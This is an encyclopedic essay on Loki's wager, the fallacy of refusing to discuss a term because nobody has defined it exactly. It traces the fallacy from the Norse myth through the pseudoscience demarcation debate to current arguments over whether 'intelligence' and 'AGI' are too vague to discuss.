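# Loki's wager: refusing to discuss what cannot be precisely defined

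## The myth, the fallacy and its relation to the continuum fallacy

Loki's wager is the fallacy of insisting that people cannot discuss a term because nobody has defined it exactly, or because nobody could. It is an informal fallacy, meaning that the fault lies in the argument's content and use rather than its logical form. The name refers to a Norse myth in which the god Loki bets his head, loses, and keeps it by quibbling about his neck. Writers on reasoning often mention Loki's wager together with the continuum fallacy, the inference that two things do not really differ because no sharp line separates them. Some treat it as a variety of the continuum fallacy.

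### The tale and its retellings

The story comes from the Prose Edda, a thirteenth-century Icelandic work on myth and poetry. Snorri Sturluson tells it in *Skáldskaparmál*, the part on the language of poets, to explain why gold is called "Sif's hair". Arthur Gilchrist Brodeur's English translation dates from 1916.

Loki cuts off the goddess Sif's hair, and Thor forces him to get her new hair made of gold from the dwarves. The smiths who make it also make a ship and a spear. Loki then bets his head with another dwarf, Brokkr, that Brokkr's brother Sindri cannot make three treasures as good. Sindri makes a boar with golden bristles, a gold ring and a hammer. A fly stings Brokkr while he works the bellows, and the hammer's handle comes out a little short. Odin, Thor and Freyr still judge the hammer the best of the treasures and award the bet to Brokkr.

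Loki offers to buy his head back, and Brokkr refuses. Loki runs off in shoes that carry him through air and over water, but Thor catches him. When Brokkr moves to cut off the head, Loki replies that Brokkr "might have the head, but not the neck". Brokkr sews Loki's lips together instead, using his brother's awl because his own knife will not cut them. Loki then rips out the thong. The story of the sewing is probably older than the book, since a commentary on the Old Norse poem *Lokasenna* mentions a Viking Age stone carving that seems to show the torn mouth.

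In the Old Norse, Loki's plea is about ownership. He had staked his head but not his neck, so the dwarf owned only the head and could not cut it off without cutting the neck. Nobody in the scene disputes where the neck begins, and Loki could have made the same plea even if everyone had agreed exactly where it did. Portia uses the same device in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, where the bond entitles Shylock to a pound of flesh but no blood, and nobody in the courtroom has trouble telling flesh from blood.

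The quarrel over the boundary comes from modern retellings. The philosopher Maarten Boudry's chapter *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* (2013) ends with a version in which the parties find that some parts are obviously neck, some clearly head and some disputable. They never agree, so Loki keeps his head and neck. In io9's *Loki's Wager is Why You Can't Win Arguments on the Internet*, the haggling goes on for days. The article includes a joke that the dwarves should have settled for half a head and cut above the lower jaw. The reasoning is sound, because some of Loki is plainly head however wide the disputed zone, and Brokkr could have taken that part.

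### How the tale became the name of a fallacy

The recorded history of the name is short and mostly online. By January 2008, people were commenting on an entry for "Loki's wager" in a volunteer-written online encyclopedia. Five years later, Boudry presented it as an established term in argumentation theory for the unreasonable insistence that some term cannot be defined and therefore cannot be discussed, but he cited no work in that field for it. He used it against the philosopher Larry Laudan, who had dismissed the search for a line between science and pseudoscience. A May 2023 copy of the encyclopedia entry, iiab.live's *Loki's Wager*, has nearly the same definition as Boudry's, and either could be based on the other. None of these sources identifies who coined the name.

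Loki's wager has little support in standard works on fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* reviews fifteen core fallacies from the textbook tradition, and Loki's wager is not one of them. For *The Argument of the Beard* (1996), the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton searched more than two hundred logic textbooks for the "argument of the beard", an older name for the continuum fallacy. Only nine listed even that. His article does not mention Loki.

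The error was described long before it was called Loki's wager. In *Straight and Crooked Thinking* (1930), the psychologist Robert Thouless listed thirty-four dishonest tricks of argument. Number 27 is the argument of the beard, and number 28 is the "illegitimate use of or demand for definition". He complains of people who badger an opponent to define his terms so that they can play with clear-cut ideas, like counters in a game, when the things under discussion are much less clear-cut.

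### The form of the argument

Written out, Loki's wager has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has given an exact definition of the term T (or nobody can).
2. People may discuss a term only after someone has defined it exactly.
3. Therefore people may not discuss T, and a claim that contains T needs no answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so checking the argument's logical form will not reveal the mistake. The first premise is often true. The mistake is in the second, which speakers usually leave unstated and few would defend if they had to state it. Accepting it would rule out discussing heads, beards and religion. It would also rule out defining T, because any definition contains other words, each of which would need its own exact definition first.

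Thouless adds that in matters of degree, an exact definition can make thinking worse. Suppose we call paper "white" if it reflects more than 80 per cent of the light that falls on it. Sheets that reflect 81 and 95 per cent are then both white, and a sheet that reflects 79 per cent is grey. Yet the grey sheet differs from the nearer white one by only two percentage points, while the two white ones differ by fourteen. Someone who reasons from this exact definition without the measurements will group the sheets badly.

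A reader's question in Logically Fallacious' *Loki's Wager*, a page on a website about fallacies, gives an everyday example. Murray holds that people should not make comments that are offensive to minorities. Christine asks who gets to define "offensiveness", and adds that if the two of them cannot agree on what is offensive, the topic is irrelevant. Her question is reasonable, but what she adds is fallacious. She has given no reason to think Murray wrong, and some remarks are offensive by any standard that either of them is likely to hold, so they could still discuss the topic. Boudry makes the same point about pseudoscience, arguing that some theories are borderline but that clear cases on both sides are enough to make the distinction workable.

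### Vagueness, ambiguity and the heap

A term can lack an exact definition for quite different reasons, and two of them matter here.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The usual example is "bald". A man with no hair is clearly bald and a man with a full head of hair clearly is not, but competent speakers hesitate or disagree about some men in between. More facts, such as the exact number of hairs, would not help, because ordinary use of the word does not settle whether these men are bald.

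A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be sharp or vague. "Billion" has meant a thousand million to Americans and, for a long time, a million million to the British. Both meanings are exact, but a reader of an old budget may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Asking which meaning the writer had in mind resolves the ambiguity. It doesn't help with "bald", because everyone has the same meaning in mind and the borderline cases remain.

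Vagueness is the source of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Walton follows ancient tradition in crediting it to Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher. The paradox starts with a heap of 10,000 grains of sand, from which someone removes one grain at a time.

- 10,000 grains make a heap.
- Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.
- So 9,999 grains make a heap.
- So 9,998 grains make a heap.
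- After 9,999 removals, one grain makes a heap. After one more, no grains at all make a heap.

Every step has the simple, valid form "if this, then that; this; therefore that". The starting point is true, and the rule about one grain looks true because no one can see the difference a grain makes, yet the conclusion is absurd. Rejecting the rule blocks the conclusion, but it means accepting that some exact number of grains, say 4,217, makes a heap although 4,216 do not, and hardly anyone can believe that of a word like "heap". The same argument works for any vague term if the steps are small enough. Walton takes a version from the philosopher Max Black that starts from the premise that everyone four feet tall is short, adds a tenth of an inch at each step, and reaches people seven feet tall in 360 steps.

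Walton mentions one reply, fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. On the crudest scale, "n grains make a heap" is true to degree n divided by 10,000. The rule about removing a grain is then true to degree 0.9999 at every step, which explains why it seems harmless. But each use lowers the heap statement's degree of truth by one ten-thousandth, so 10,000 uses reduce it from 1 to 0. Walton still finds this solution somewhat arbitrary, because there will be some last case to which the word applies at all. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. For everyday reasoning, it matters more that everyone takes the absurd conclusion that heaps do not differ from single grains as a sign that the argument went wrong somewhere.

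### Two fallacies with different conclusions

The continuum fallacy is what results when someone does accept that kind of conclusion:

1. A series of small steps connects A and B, and no sharp line separates them.
2. Therefore A and B do not really differ.

The name "continuum fallacy" goes back at least to T. Edward Damer's 1980 textbook, quoted by Walton, which uses "the fallacy of the continuum" for what others called the beard. In this fallacy, the inference itself is bad. Thouless imagines a printer who orders a roll of white paper and receives a black one. When he complains, the factory argues that no paper is 100 per cent white, that the roll it sent is not 0 per cent white, and that nobody can draw an exact line between white papers and the rest. All three claims are true, but they don't show that the black roll is white, so the printer sends it back.

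This is a continuum fallacy but not Loki's wager. The people at the factory are willing to talk about white paper, and they want the printer to accept a false claim about it. Christine, by contrast, can grant that offensive remarks differ from harmless ones and still decline to discuss them. Someone who commits the continuum fallacy claims that there is no real difference, while someone who uses Loki's wager rules out making any claims about the subject.

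Loki's wager also occurs where there is no continuum. The writer at io9 gives "free speech" as a favourite example of a word that makes arguments hopeless. People fight over whether a boycott, or a publisher's refusal to print something, limits free speech, and the writer concludes that they cannot argue the point because there is no way to determine what free speech is. That conclusion is itself an instance of Loki's wager. The term resists definition largely because it is ambiguous. Some people mean a legal protection against the state, like the one in the First Amendment to the US Constitution, while others mean a wider freedom to speak without private punishment. No series of small steps leads from the first meaning to the second. Once the speakers say which they mean, they can argue the point. A customers' boycott does not limit free speech in the legal sense, because no government takes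 part in it, but it may in the wider sense. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is ambiguous in a similar way.

A later version of the encyclopedia entry calls Loki's wager a kind of continuum fallacy and cites Logically Fallacious in support, although the reader's question there describes Loki's wager only as "a related concept". Walton offers this view better support, though he doesn't use the name "Loki's wager". He describes the essence of the beard argument as telling an opponent that their key term is vague, so their use of it is illegitimate and their argument is refuted. This is very close to Loki's wager. However, Walton takes the description from Thouless, who gave the beard and the badgering for definitions separate numbers in his list.

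Thouless's arrangement is better. The two tricks often start from the same question. He quotes a stock challenge of his day: when does a man become a capitalist, and is a working man with £25 in the bank a capitalist? Someone who asks this may go on to deny that owners of capital differ from workers, which is the continuum fallacy, or to demand that everyone stop using the word "capitalist", which is Loki's wager. A hurried speaker may do both. But Loki's wager does not need the continuum fallacy, and in the modern version of the myth the fallacy would have ruined Loki's defence, which depends on head and neck being different things. If they did not really differ, a dwarf with a right to the head would have had a right to the neck too.

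The difference also affects which reply is useful. The printer can answer the factory by holding up a white sheet beside the black one. But clear cases will not help two people discuss "free speech" until they say which freedom they mean.

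## How to tell a fair demand for a definition from a refusal to discuss

A demand for a definition is fair when a term is too imprecise for the discussion and a more precise meaning could change the conclusion. It becomes Loki's wager when someone treats the missing definition as a reason to stop a discussion that could go on without it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far people can get without definitions, with good arguments on both sides.

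### Why definitions matter

The best-known advocate of definitions is Socrates, as Plato portrays him in the early dialogues. In the *Euthyphro*, he meets a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now. Socrates wants to know what makes all pious acts pious, so that he can judge any act by that standard. His demand is reasonable because Euthyphro's example is the case in dispute. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father.

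Euthyphro hurries off without having found a definition, but by then the reader can see that he had little right to be so confident. Pigliucci and Boudry observe in *Why the Demarcation Problem Matters* that philosophers who ask "What is X?" are often trying to expose wrong ways of thinking about X.

Definitions also show when a word changes meaning mid-argument. One example is the old argument that every law has a lawgiver, that nature has laws, and that nature therefore has a lawgiver. "Law" means a rule that somebody issues in the first premise and a regularity in the second. If we use either definition throughout, one of the premises loses its support. Two people can also use a word differently without noticing and then argue about different things. The argumentation theorists Walton and Macagno hold that the main role of a definition is to settle what is at issue.

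### Why people can often do without them

In a 1966 commentary on the *Euthyphro*, the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of assuming that people who know they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it, so examples don't help anyone find out what it means. Geach called this the Socratic fallacy. He answered that people know many things they can only state in words they cannot define, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a formal definition.

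Gerasimos Santas replied in 1972 that the early dialogues do not commit Socrates to this assumption, since Socrates himself relies on examples. In the *Laches*, a general defines courage as standing firm in the ranks, and Socrates points to soldiers who fight bravely while retreating. His objection works only because both men recognise these soldiers as brave before either has a definition. Other passages fit Geach's reading better, such as the one in the *Hippias Major* where Socrates imagines a critic asking how he can know which things are beautiful if he cannot say what beauty is.

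Socrates comes closest to Loki's wager in the *Meno*, where he wants to settle what virtue is before asking whether it is teachable. But when Meno insists on the second question, Socrates takes it up and argues hypothetically that virtue is teachable if it is a kind of knowledge.

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether everything a word covers must share a feature. In sections 66 to 71 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks what board games, card games, ball games and athletic games have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming there must be something. He finds only overlapping similarities, like the build, features and gait that recur in a family. We can explain the word "game" by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. We can also draw a boundary for a special purpose, but the word was usable before we drew it. The logician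 Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and held that an area without clear boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replied that it makes sense to point and tell someone to stand roughly there.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, treats "science" as a word of this kind. But similarity to examples is a poor guide when somebody is copying the examples. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, cite the historian Naomi Oreskes's observation that homeopathy and creation science have their own journals, textbooks and conferences. Anyone who wants to exclude them from science has to say which similarities count, and that is a step towards a definition.

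In chapter 11 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked the belief that precise reasoning needs precisely defined terms. In science, he argued, a definition such as "a puppy is a young dog" only introduces a short label for a longer phrase and gives no information about puppies. A geologist can study sand dunes without a rule for how many inches of sand make a dune. If a question calls for more precision, the geologist can write "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". Popper advised phrasing claims so that little depends on the exact meaning of the words.

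That advice doesn't help when a decision depends on what the word means. If a law forbids building on dunes, a landowner with a low bank of sand can fairly ask what counts as a dune.

### A test in four questions

Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno set out common patterns of reasoning in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). One of them is a criticism of vague terms:

- The argument occurs in a discussion that requires a certain level of precision.
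- Some term in the argument is too vague for that level.
- Therefore we should reject the argument as deficient.

Unlike Loki's wager, this pattern ties the required precision to a particular discussion and gives the critic something to prove. The book distinguishes questioning a claim, which need not commit the questioner to anything, from making one, which calls for reasons. So someone who only asks what a word means doesn't need an argument, but someone who rejects a conclusion because a word is vague has asserted both premises and should be ready to defend them.

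The premises supply the first two questions of a test, and two more complete it:

1. How much precision does this discussion need?
2. Does the term fall short of it?
3. Does the shortfall affect the conclusion?
4. Would the objector accept any workable definition?

Suppose a forecast of heavy rain leads someone to suggest cancelling a picnic. Nobody needs to know how many millimetres make rain heavy to decide. But an insurance policy that pays festival organisers after "heavy rain" should give a figure, because some claims will fall near the line.

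For the second question, it helps to check whether the difficulty lies in the definition or in the facts. *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience* (Hansson, 2025) separates defining a term from diagnosing a case. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, yet even a specialist may struggle to tell whether a particular patient has one. A sharper definition would not help the specialist, who needs better evidence.

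The third question matters because a term can be too vague in general and still clear enough for the case at hand. If 90 millimetres of rain fell on the festival in an afternoon, the insurer could not reasonably cite the policy's lack of a definition of "heavy" as grounds for refusing to pay, since any threshold either side could plausibly propose would be lower. If 12 millimetres fell, the claim might depend on where the threshold was set.

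The fourth question comes last because it concerns the objector's behaviour, and a stubborn objector may still be right that a term is too vague. The answer shows whether offering more definitions is worthwhile. Rejecting one definition is weak evidence of a refusal to discuss, since the definition may be bad. The evidence is stronger if the objector cannot say what a better definition would have to do, or rejects every proposal because some borderline case remains, a standard almost no ordinary word could meet.

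We can apply the test to Murray and Christine's discussion of whether people should avoid comments that are offensive to minorities. Murray's view needs little precision as advice on manners, and "offensive" is precise enough for slurs and deliberate insults. The word is too vague to classify some jokes, but that doesn't affect his conclusion about the clear cases. If he were proposing a law with fines, Christine's question about who gets to define "offensiveness" would be one of the first things to settle.

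An answer on Logically Fallacious continues their conversation. Murray compares "offensive" to "reasonable doubt" in law. He admits that there will be grey areas but says that people can still avoid clearly offensive comments. Christine accepts this and suggests that people should consider how their comments might affect others. Her demand was fair in this version, because she accepted an answer that hardly defined the word and did not hold out for an exact definition.

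### The dispute over "pseudoscience"

The scholarly argument in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (Laudan 1983) is harder to classify. Laudan argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Several American states had recently passed laws requiring schools to teach "creation science" alongside evolution, and opponents objected that it was not science. Laudan thought that no available criterion could justify this objection. He reasoned that we need conditions that are both necessary and sufficient to say that one thing is science and another is not. Necessary conditions alone might show that astrology is not a science but could never show that physics is one, and sufficient conditions alone could do only the reverse. The criterion must also fit the clear cases, identify a difference in how well supported scientific and unscientific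 beliefs are, and be precise enough to apply. Otherwise, he wrote, it is "no better than no criterion at all".

Laudan found that the existing proposals failed. Popper had suggested that scientific claims are falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against them, but so are the claims of people who believe the Earth is flat. Another proposal was that scientific claims are well tested. But scientists put forward untested conjectures, while carpenters have convincing evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Laudan concluded that the beliefs people call scientific are too varied to share a feature of the required kind. He recommended dropping "pseudo-science" and "unscientific", which he called "hollow phrases".

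Boudry replies that Laudan treated two problems as one. The normative problem is to separate science from pseudoscience, which doesn't deserve belief. The territorial problem is to separate science from respectable neighbours such as philosophy, history and everyday reasoning. The carpentry example concerns only the territorial problem, since nobody thinks that carpentry is a pseudoscience. Laudan complains that Popper's criterion lets in bad claims and that the well-tested criterion lets in good ones, but only the first complaint matters to someone who wants to expose quackery.

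Boudry thinks rejecting the normative distinction is a Loki's wager, because the clear cases on both sides are enough to justify the distinction. He does not say this about the territorial distinction. Scientific theories rest on philosophical assumptions and good philosophy draws on scientific findings, so he compares separating science from philosophy to separating the flour and sugar in a cake. No genuine science depends on a pseudoscience in this way. He also thinks much less is at stake in the territorial distinction, because a belief can deserve acceptance whichever side of the line it falls on.

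The existence of clear cases cannot explain why Boudry treats the two distinctions differently, because the distinction between science and philosophy has them too. Measuring the boiling point of a liquid is clearly science, and asking whether numbers exist is clearly philosophy. His better reason is that little depends on where this line falls. Declining to draw a line for that reason is not Loki's wager, since it does not stop anyone from discussing the subject.

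Laudan can defend himself in the same way. His demand for precision does fail the test, and Hansson calls it unreasonable. A criterion that separates astrology from chemistry but leaves string theory in doubt is better than none, and Laudan himself accepts that people largely agree on the clear cases. But he also has an argument that does not depend on vagueness. He thinks that once we know how well the evidence supports a claim, it matters little whether the claim is scientific, so he wants critics of creationism to go straight to the evidence. Loki used his quibble to save his head, but Laudan's proposal does not shield creationists from criticism, so it is unfair to call this part of his case a Loki's wager.

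Laudan also does not rule out every definition in advance. He says he cannot prove that no criterion is possible. Bárdos and Tuboly discuss a kind that his paper does not consider, based on the philosopher Mario Bunge's list of ten components of science. These include a trained research community, up-to-date background knowledge and a growing stock of well-confirmed results. A field would count as a science if it had at least seven of the ten. Bárdos and Tuboly note that this allows 176 combinations. Any two sciences would share at least four components, but no component would have to belong to all sciences. The rule is still a necessary and sufficient condition, so a definition can meet Laudan's demand for such a condition without naming a feature that every science shares. He could fairly object that the number seven is arbitrary, and that some items on the list, such as a society that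 tolerates research, have little to do with whether a belief is well supported.

His argument that the word is unnecessary is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* replies that merely calling creationism wrong would erase the difference between pseudoscience and other errors, because pseudoscience comes with defences against criticism. Boudry borrows a definition from Hansson's earlier work that allows for this difference. A doctrine is pseudoscience if it deals with a scientific subject, lacks adequate support, and its leading proponents try to make it seem well supported. A parapsychologist who explains every failed experiment by the presence of sceptics probably meets the last condition, while an honest researcher who misreads an instrument does not, even though "unreliable" would describe the results of both.

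In *Diagnosing Pseudoscience* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Boudry moves closer to Laudan by granting that philosophers were right to abandon the old attempt to define pseudoscience from first principles. He now starts from doctrines that people commonly regard as pseudosciences and looks for strategies their defenders share. He still thinks the word is useful and still separates the normative problem from the territorial one. But his concession makes it harder to describe all of Laudan's criticism as a Loki's wager, since part of it was a correct judgement about a failed project.

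### When the speaker is the one avoiding discussion

People can easily accuse anyone who asks for clarity of using Loki's wager, especially when they have just learned about the fallacy. Suppose a shop sells a supplement that "supports immunity", and a customer asks whether this means fewer colds. The seller answers that nobody can define health exactly and that the customer is quibbling. The customer is willing to discuss the supplement and wants to know which claim to check. The vague wording protects the seller from being wrong.

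Boudry describes how pseudoscientists begin with a bold interpretation of a claim and switch to a weaker one when the evidence goes against them. A psychic who says that "a fatherly figure stands behind you" may mean a dead father, but can settle for an uncle or an old teacher. Similarly, if biologists show that one species gave rise to another, a creationist who holds that evolution between "kinds" is impossible can reply that both belong to the same kind. If "kind" came to mean whatever group evolution has stayed within, the claim could never be false, but it would no longer set any limit on what evolution can do. Boudry also describes speakers who avoid criticism by never committing themselves, such as advocates of intelligent design who refuse to say how the designer worked.

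The meaning of a psychic's "fatherly figure" changes with the client's answers, whereas an ordinary vague word like "bald" means the same whoever gains from it. A listener can therefore ask the speaker, before the evidence comes in, to name something that would count against the claim. Someone whose words are merely vague can usually name something, while an evasive speaker will resist or explain the example away when it turns up.

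A change of meaning can be honest. Scientists also adjust their theories after failed predictions, and Boudry accepts that some of these adjustments are respectable. One sign of an honest change is that the speaker admits the original claim failed and can say what would count against the new one.

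## The objection that "intelligence" and "AGI" are too vague

Critics often complain that nobody has properly defined "intelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). This complaint becomes a Loki's wager when someone infers from it that nobody can say anything about the risks or effects of AI. Most critics instead conclude that people should use more exact words or that researchers should pursue a different goal, and both conclusions leave everyone free to discuss what AI systems may do. People in AI debates rarely use the name "Loki's wager", even when they are complaining about that inference.

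### Critics of the word "AGI"

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that AGI is undefinable and that people should drop the term. The best definition he can think of is a system that could do about 90 per cent of economically important non-physical tasks about as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He rejects it because the list of important tasks keeps changing. Machines have already taken over copying manuscripts, typesetting and checking spelling, so by the standards of earlier economies AGI has arrived several times. If we fix the list at January 2025, the term's meaning will change when we update the list, and if we include all future tasks, nobody can test whether a system qualifies.

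A fixed list of tasks is more useful than Togelius allows. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, which they revise from time to time. A forecast about the tasks of January 2025 would likewise keep its meaning however the economy changed. So "undefinable" is too strong, but Togelius's practical complaint doesn't depend on that word. When someone predicts that AGI will arrive by a certain date and have a certain effect, one listener imagines autonomous robots and another a godlike being, while the speaker may only mean a language model that writes very good Python, so the prediction could be true in one sense and false in another.

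His demand therefore passes the four-question test for a fair demand. The discussion needs more precision than the word provides, the difference can change the conclusion, and he says what he would accept instead, which is for speakers to name the capabilities they have in mind and the parts of life those would affect. Although his title sounds like a refusal to discuss the subject, he says people should talk more about how AI may transform society.

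Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, thinks the term "AGI" used to be more useful. People have long disagreed about whether AGI must match humans or exceed them, and whether it must do so at all tasks or only mental ones. AI systems became very good at some things while remaining poor at others, and by early 2026 some serious people were saying that AGI had arrived while others thought it was at least a decade away. If AI had improved evenly, systems might have met all these definitions at about the same time. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that people can point to from far off, though pointing doesn't help once they are inside it. She suggests naming milestones instead, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

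In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered the demand for a definition with an analogy to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region's borders matter only on arrival, since a driver leaving Chicago heads west whether or not Santa Cruz is included. But someone who lives in Santa Cruz and wants a grant for Bay Area residents needs to know where the border is.

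Irving and Toner can both be right. Irving's comparison applies to questions that have the same answer under every reasonable definition, such as whether AI systems are learning to do more kinds of work. Toner argues that AI has now reached the point where the definitions disagree, so people who agree on all the facts can still give different answers to "Has AGI arrived?" The comparison also assumes that the definitions are similar. But some people require an AGI to be conscious, while others require only that it can do office work, and preparing for one of these may be poor preparation for the other.

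### Critics of the concept and the goal

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects instead that general intelligence refers to nothing real. In October 2025 she compared it to phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, and said that a richer scientific account can explain anything the concept once explained. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, quotes her and summarises the reasoning: scientists now divide intelligence into many capabilities, which can occur in different combinations.

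A definition would not answer Vallor's objection, which concerns the facts about minds. Chemists could say fairly clearly what they meant by phlogiston, but it didn't exist. Her objection gives people a reason to discuss particular capabilities.

The blogger grants most of this but thinks AGI still makes sense as a kind of product. "Word processor" doesn't name a single scientific ability either, yet everyone knows roughly what the product does, and it changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. An AGI could likewise be a machine that covers enough mental tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people. The blogger concedes that if "general intelligence" is only a label for a bundle of tasks, nobody can assume that a future machine will have more and more of it.

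Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept of general intelligence in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they point out that people fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although humans did not evolve to do either. They also describe generality as a matter of degree. The chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, while a later algorithm that grew out of work on Go could play Go, chess and Atari games. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality and say this leaves them unsatisfied too.

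Their examples show that some minds and machines can handle many more kinds of problem than others. Vallor could accept that and still deny that one underlying ability explains it. AI systems' abilities are also uneven, so it is risky to judge a system's general intelligence from particular successes or failures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that odd mistakes do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad abilities.

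Other critics focus on the values behind the definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, while other definitions exclude physical tasks. The paper accepts such choices but argues that people should make them openly and democratically instead of presenting them as technical matters.

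They give health as another example of a thick concept, and doctors still discuss health. Whether a machine can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a question of fact, regardless of how much anyone values the ability. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), a larger group that includes the same three researchers, go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, arguing that the focus on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They may be right, but a bad goal can still have consequences if a company reaches it. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI has at least as much reason as anyone else to discuss what it might do.

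In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call the term a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability. Their complaint is fair when it concerns sales claims. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that AGI will solve climate change, and the public can reasonably ask which system will do this and how. But a sharper definition would not always help. Hanna and Bender also mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, a test that is much more precise than most but still suits the companies.

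They advise readers who hear about the "promise or threat" of AGI to ask what problems the speaker wants to paper over. This advice works less well for threats. A speaker's interests are a reason to check a warning carefully, but the warning may be true whoever profits from it. A critic who looks only at motives avoids the question of whether it is true, but this isn't a Loki's wager, because the critic's argument no longer depends on the lack of a definition.

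### Critics of arguments about risk

The fallacy appears most clearly in reports of conversations. In the 2018 blog post *But how do you define "intelligence"?*, Robinson describes repeatedly hearing the title's question asked dismissively, sometimes by AI researchers. The speakers implied that nobody could define intelligence and perhaps that AI research was therefore hopeless. That would be a Loki's wager, but the account comes from Robinson, who disagreed with the speakers and doesn't name them.

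Some experts have made similar remarks that are easier to defend. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, collected several in *What is Intelligence?*. Asked when human-level AI would exist, Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, replied that he did not consider the question answerable because he did not accept the notion as meaningful. Two other AI scientists called the term badly defined or badly formed. It is reasonable to decline to give a date, since the date depends heavily on where the threshold for human-level AI lies, but an unclear threshold would not justify refusing to consider whether machines might one day do most people's jobs.

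Muehlhauser replied that "self-driving car" had no exact definition either. A modified 1955 Studebaker could brake for obstacles but needed someone to program every turn in advance. In 1995 another car drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. People could argue about whether either was a self-driving car, but engineers made progress anyway. This is a good defence of discussing AGI and working on it, but a weaker defence of forecasting it, because a 1950 prediction of when self-driving cars would arrive could have been right or decades off, depending on which car counted.

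Engineers also had exact measures of speed and accident rates, as Muehlhauser notes. For intelligence, he offers an admittedly imprecise working definition: an agent's ability to achieve its goals across many environments, divided by the resources it uses. The best working definition depends on the question. Dividing by resources makes sense for comparing how cleverly two agents work, but it can mislead when discussing danger. Suppose one system scores 100 for achieving its goals and uses 10 units of resources, while another scores 200 and uses 40. The first is twice as intelligent by this definition (10 against 5), but people may have more to fear from the second.

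Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, wants a much stricter standard. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published on an investment firm's website, Adams (2026) argues that worries about AI destroying humanity rest on a word with no technical meaning, because nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits. He says governments should demand a formal theory at least as rigorous as computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, before they nationalise the industry or ban whole branches of research. Complexity theorists call a problem hard when they have strong grounds to doubt that any program can solve it efficiently. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a long list of cities.

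Adams is right that drastic measures need strong support. But computational hardness is a poor guide to whether AI could overpower people because, as he says, hard problems limit people too. Delivery companies plan good routes without finding the shortest ones, and an AI could become better than any human at hacking or persuasion by similar approximations. His theory would limit what such a system could do, but it wouldn't show that humans could keep up with it.

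He also calls the probability of an AI catastrophe "a type error, not a number". This part of his case is a Loki's wager. "AI systems will kill everyone by 2070" describes an event without using the word "intelligence", so the lack of a technical definition of intelligence cannot make the event's probability meaningless. Adams could still argue that nobody has good enough evidence to estimate that probability, which would be a serious but different objection.

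Some researchers share his complaint about the word but reach a milder conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They replace intelligence with the concepts of capability and power, and go on to analyse accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, also attributes some of the confusion to vagueness, then narrows the discussion to the tasks an AI would have to do well to improve its own intelligence. Both works show how to disagree sharply with people who fear superintelligence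 without waiting for a definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely less on the word "intelligence" than they used to. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define it by the work it does, which is predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. A physicist might likewise define an engine as something that produces motion, which covers both rocket engines and hamster wheels even though they have little in common inside. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind if people use "intelligence" differently elsewhere. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* answers the complaint that skills cannot be ranked on one scale. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is clearly smarter, but the comparison is easy if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

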